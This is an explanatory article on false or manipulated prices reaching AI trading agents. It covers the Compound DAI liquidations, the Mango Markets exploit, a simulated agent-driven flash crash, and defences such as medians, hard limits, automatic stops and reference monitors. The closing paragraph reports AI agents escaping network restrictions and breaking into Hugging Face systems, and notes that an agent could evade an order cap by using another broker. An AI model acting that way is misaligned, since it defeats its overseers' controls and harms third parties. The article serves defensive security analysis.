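According to OpenZeppelin's audit (2020), Compound also compared each signed price with an average of recent prices on Uniswap, an automated exchange, and allowed only a limited difference. BitpushNews reports that the limit was 20% and that DAI's price was also inflated on Uniswap but stayed fairly stable on the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex. At that limit, a Uniswap average of about $1.08 is enough for a signed price of $1.30 to pass. Conference slides from the BIS, the bank for central banks, leave open whether someone caused the spike on purpose.

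The liquidations came to $88.4 million, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations*. Suppose a borrower owed 10,000 DAI against $15,000 of ether and could borrow up to 75% of the collateral's value, or $11,250. With DAI priced at $1.30, the program valued the loan at $13,000, which was over the limit. Someone else could then repay 5,000 DAI, which the program valued at $6,500, and take ether worth 8% more than that, or $7,020. Once DAI was back at $1, the borrower had lost $7,020 of ether to clear $5,000 of debt, a net loss of $2,020.

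Compound's users voted on compensation ten months later. The proposal, *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), paid back the 8% penalty on 85.2 million repaid DAI, about 6.8 million DAI in total. The borrower in the example would have received 400 DAI, a fifth of the loss. Compound's documentation describes a version of the system that takes signed prices from Chainlink instead and still compares them with Uniswap's average.

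Something similar happened on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, during a market-wide crash on October 10, 2025. USDe, another token designed to trade at $1, fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed much closer to $1 on other large markets. Binance valued its customers' collateral at the price on its own market and liquidated their positions. It later paid about $283 million to compensate for losses involving USDe and two other tokens.

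### Real trades that moved the price

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto exchange and lender, without forging any data. He opened two accounts with about $5 million each and used one to sell contracts to the other. The contracts tracked the price of more than 480 million MNGO, Mango's own token, which traded at about 4 cents. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle, and the price rose more than tenfold within an hour.

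Each 10-cent rise in the price added about $48 million to the paper profit of the account that had bought the contracts. Mango accepted this profit as collateral, so Eisenberg could borrow other customers' deposits against it and withdraw them. The price then collapsed. He later returned about $67 million.

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango.

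None of these cases involved a language model, but an agent that trades on a single signed feed has the same weakness. If its owner had told it to sell USDe below $0.95, it would have sold at Binance's price on October 10, even with every signature valid.

### Taking the median of several sources

More exchanges would have helped Compound's borrowers. A common form of corroboration is to collect prices from several sources and use the median, the middle value after sorting. If at most f of n independent sources are wrong, the median always lies between the lowest and the highest correct price, provided that

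n ≥ 2f + 1.

To see why, take n = 2f + 1, so that f prices rank above the median and f below it. If the median were higher than every correct price, the median and all f prices above it would be wrong. That would make f + 1 wrong prices, one more than the assumption allows. The same argument rules out a median below every correct price.

Five sources can therefore tolerate two wrong ones:

| Prices from five sources | Wrong prices | Median | Mean |
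|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 99.9, 100.0, 100.1, 100.2 | 1 | 100.0 | 92.04 |
| 60, 60, 100.0, 100.1, 100.2 | 2 | 100.0 | 84.06 |
| 60, 60, 60, 100.1, 100.2 | 3 | 60 | 76.06 |

An agent also receives the result in the last row if three of its five sources copy one upstream feed and that feed is wrong. Suppose each feed is wrong 1% of the time. If all five sources are independent, at least three are wrong at once in about one in 100,000 requests. If three of them copy one feed, that happens in one in 100 requests, so the agent gains nothing over using that feed alone.

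The remedy is to count each upstream feed once. The last row then contains only three prices, 60, 100.1 and 100.2, with a median of 100.1. Wang and Saxena list such a rule among the open problems for trading agents, because an attacker may be able to create new sources cheaply. If companies that resell an exchange's quotes keep the exchange's original signature, the agent's software can use it to recognise three copies of one quote and count them once.

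Even independent data companies get their US stock prices from the same few exchanges. Comparing the companies' prices can reveal a mistake by one company, but not a mistake by the exchange where the stock trades.

Four exchanges would not have been enough in Compound's case. Coinbase Pro and Uniswap showed inflated prices while Kraken and Bitfinex did not, and the rule requires five sources to tolerate two wrong ones. The rule could not have helped at Mango, because Eisenberg had moved the price on all three exchanges the oracle used.

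### Delay and disagreement in fast markets

Correct prices also differ between sources when a market moves quickly. Suppose a stock falls from $100 to $96 within ten seconds, and five honest sources with different delays report 96.0, 96.8, 98.0, 99.2 and 100.0. The median is 98.0, although the stock already trades at 96. If an attacker controls the two fastest sources and makes both report 200, the median rises to 100.0, which is within the range of the three remaining honest prices but $4 above the current price.

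The software can refuse to trade unless, say, three of the five prices lie within 0.5% of the median. In this example only the median price is within that range, so the agent waits. As with range checks, the delay is most expensive when the fall is real and the owner wants to sell.

If s of the n sources don't respond, the remaining n − s have to satisfy the rule, so n must be at least 2f + 1 + s. Five sources can tolerate two wrong answers if they all respond, but only one wrong answer if two don't respond. Requiring agreement from one particular source is riskier still. OpenZeppelin found that if the Uniswap average in Compound's system were ever zero, no signed price could match it, so Compound could not update that price.

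### Limits that do not depend on the price being right

A hard limit restricts what the agent can do whether or not anyone has noticed a false price. Suppose an account holds $10,000, and ordinary code allows at most $2,000 per order and stops all trading for the day after a loss of $300. The agent then receives a validly signed quote of $150 for a stock worth $100. By the formula for a purchase with a limit set from a false price, it can lose at most

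$2,000 × (1 − 100/150) = $667.

Without the order cap, the agent could spend the whole account and lose $3,333. The daily loss cap prevents a second loss but not the first, because the software measures a loss only after the trade. The software also has to value the account at the broker's prices, because the false quote would make the purchase look like a bargain or a fair deal.

An order's size is a poor guide to its risk when an agent trades options, which Robinhood has allowed since July 2026. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price. In an example from Wang and Saxena, an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100, buys one at $95 as protection and collects $1 per share. A contract covers 100 shares, so the agent can lose at most $400. If a manipulated agent leaves out the protective purchase, it can lose $9,900. The order looks no larger, so the limit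 has to apply to the most the whole position could lose.

The code that enforces a limit must also be able to stop trading without waiting for the model. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to make a decision, and a price can collapse and recover in that time. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested this kind of automatic stop in a simulated market, along with position limits and corroboration.

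### How the simulated agents decide

To test how models trade during a crash, Wang and Saxena gave the three models from their hoax tests, Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini, 108 invented market situations, three times each. The agent again held 300 shares. The situations combined nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%, with three stocks and two kinds of position, one just bought and one down 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

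The report made DeepSeek and Gemini sell in every case and Luna in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Other bad news had a similar effect, as did a prompt modelled on designs with several specialised agents.

The models differed more when there was no report. Luna never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after the price fell if it had just opened its position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

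The simulation uses these percentages as probabilities. If DeepSeek sold in 89% of the matching cases, an agent that follows DeepSeek sells with 89% probability. Each simulated agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at times staggered across the agents.

### How the simulated market works

The market trades one stock for an hour in steps of one second. The stock is always worth $100. In each step, the price changes by

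Δp = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise,

where λ is the price change per share. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise fivefold when the market becomes volatile. Traders who know the stock's value pull the price back. For every dollar by which the price is too low, they buy 80 shares per second.

This last number largely determines how far the price falls. A seller of 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 shares per second, and the value traders buy that many once the price is $2.50 too low. In the simulation, this seller alone lowers the price by 2.6%. If 400 agents sell their combined 120,000 shares within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 per second, and the value traders buy that many only once the price is $6.25 too low. The actual fall is deeper, probably because the orders arrive 300 shares at a time and λ rises during the fall.

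Wang and Saxena tested three shocks, with 50 runs per setting:

- **A fake headline:** the report of an SEC investigation reaches each agent with a probability of 14 in 15. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- **A large seller:** someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes for ordinary reasons.
- **An outside crash:** someone sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the US flash crash of May 2010.

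The agents received true prices in every scenario. In the second and third scenarios they received no false information, so signing the data would not have changed the outcome.

### Crashes caused by the agents

Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With the fake headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30% and 200 agents in 92%. With 300 or more agents, the price crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of the value of their holdings compared with keeping the shares.

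The agents also made ordinary falls worse. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the large seller caused a flash crash in 94% of runs. With 400 of them, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Agents that followed Luna did not add to either fall, because Luna does not sell in response to price changes.

US exchanges also pause trading in a stock whose price stays at the edge of its price band. The simulated pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average at the centre of the band fell along with the price. In the outside crash, the pause started about twice per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9%.

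### Controls that prevented the crashes

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The automatic stop freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds, without calling the model. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and bar an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

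| Controls | Fake headline | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic stop | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration removed the effect of the fake headline but not of the two price shocks, because in those the agents were reacting to real prices. It worked against the headline because the set-up never lets a second source confirm a fake. When Wang and Saxena let the check fail for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs crashed. Using the automatic stop and the hard limits together prevented every crash in that case.

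The hard limits alone still allowed crashes in 6% of headline runs, because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. At that loss, the limits stop an agent from trading but don't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this rule with a stop-loss, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales lowered the price enough to trigger more agents' stop-losses.

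The automatic stop sometimes triggers when it isn't needed. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Based on the market's parameters, a fall of roughly 16 cents within a minute should trigger it, and one agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents. A less sensitive setting reduced the false halts to 0.2 per hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still kept price falls within 1.5 percentage points of those without agents.

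### What the simulation can show

The simulation shows how agents that each behave sensibly on their own can cause a crash, and which controls interrupt it, but not how likely such a crash is. All the agents hold the same stock, most read the same headline, and the value traders always know the stock's true value and always have money to buy. In a real panic, nobody knows the true value with that certainty, so a fall could last longer than the few minutes it takes in the simulation.

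Wang and Saxena tested how much the results depend on their choices. In one check, Luna itself made each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline, in 10,003 separate calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the fixed probabilities.

They also tested 14 changes to the market and the agents. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run for all but one of these changes. The exception was giving the agents decision cycles of different lengths, between one and ten minutes, which reduced the share of runs with a crash to 13%. With 600 agents, that share rose to 97%. Real agents have different cycles, so this variant is probably more realistic than the main one.

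The number of agents needed grows with the size of the market. A market five times deeper took 1,500 agents, about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But each agent would have to hold 300 shares of the same stock, worth $30,000 at the simulated price, while the average account held about $1,000 in mid-2026. Agents on such accounts could cause a crash like this only if the stock were very thinly traded or if there were many more of them.

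The experiment also did not include a false price. The automatic stop and the hard limits rely on broker or market prices, so they would fail if the same false price reached both the model and the code that enforces the limits.

### What US rules require of brokers

Brokers must already apply some hard limits to their customers' orders. Under the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, broker-dealers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also have controls designed to reject obvious errors, such as orders with an unreasonable price or size and apparent duplicates.

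These checks also apply to an agent's orders, because they depend on the order itself, regardless of who or what wrote it. Robinhood says it does not supervise customers' agents, but the checks still apply. If a broker passes an order to another firm that sends it to the exchange, the second firm must run the checks.

The rule protects brokers and markets more than the customer. If an agent with $10,000 in cash orders 40 shares at up to $150 each, the order costs at most $6,000 and passes a credit check. A price check may block the order if the stock trades at $100, but would probably allow a limit of $105. The rule also does not require a broker to check whether the purchase fits the owner's instructions.

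The rule also might not prevent a crash like the simulated one. Each agent sells 300 shares it owns at a normal price, so every order can pass when checked individually. The rule covers only securities, which leaves out many crypto tokens.

In the European Union, the regulation RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check orders in advance and to have a switch that cancels all open orders. It does not apply to a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena know of no public document that translates the US and EU duties into controls an auditor could check in an agent.

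### Four approaches compared

Mao and colleagues recommend combining several layers of protection, from checks on tools to safeguards in the market. The case for combining them becomes clearer when the failures are set side by side:

| What goes wrong | Does a provider's signature reveal it? | Does a median of independent sources reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A relay changes 49.60 to 48.90 | Yes | Yes, if the other prices take a different route |
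| One exchange's price spikes, as with DAI in 2020 | No | Yes, with enough exchanges |
| A trader moves the price everywhere, as at Mango | No | No |
| The model makes a bad decision on a true price | No | No |

A hard limit reveals none of these failures but can reduce the loss from all of them.

The best argument for signing at the source is that a signature detects a change of one cent as reliably as a change of 60%, without false alarms on genuine quotes if the software works properly. Signing also needs no second source, which matters for account balances because only the broker has them. However, it cannot detect any error that occurs before signing.

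Checking a signed price against other sources can reveal, before a trade, that it is out of line with the rest of the market. The agent's owner can set up this check without waiting for providers to adopt a new standard. It fails when the sources share an origin or someone moves the whole market, and it works least well when prices change quickly.

Limits can protect the agent even when nobody foresaw the cause of the error, but they allow losses that stay within them. If the daily loss cap is $300, an attacker who keeps each day's loss just under it can still take nearly $6,000 from a $10,000 account in 20 trading days. A separate cap on the total loss since the account opened would stop this earlier.

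*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, argues for treating the model itself as untrusted. Ordinary code, called a reference monitor, checks every action the model requests against a fixed policy before allowing it. The paper recommends this because attackers have repeatedly found ways around defences built into models, while operating systems have long contained untrusted programs. The monitor applies the same rules whether the model was deceived, made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

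The paper does not treat signed data as a solution, because data can be wrong even when its origin is proven. It describes a method that labels data by source and tracks where it goes. This method is hard to use in trading because when a model reads a signed quote together with unsigned news, nobody can tell which shaped the order, so the order has to carry both labels. A rule against trades based on unsigned data would then block every order from an agent that reads ordinary news.

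The more precisely the owner can state the policy, the more a monitor can protect. The policy could include the owner's 2% rule for ROAR, but a program that can check the whole rule could also carry it out without a model. Owners use a model for instructions such as "sell if the news looks bad", which no simple rule captures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that turning such instructions into a reliable policy remains unsolved.

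A monitor also has to cover every route by which an agent can act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages, and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to gaps in the restrictions, not to a flaw in the approach. A trading agent could get around a cap on orders at one broker more simply, by trading through an account at another.
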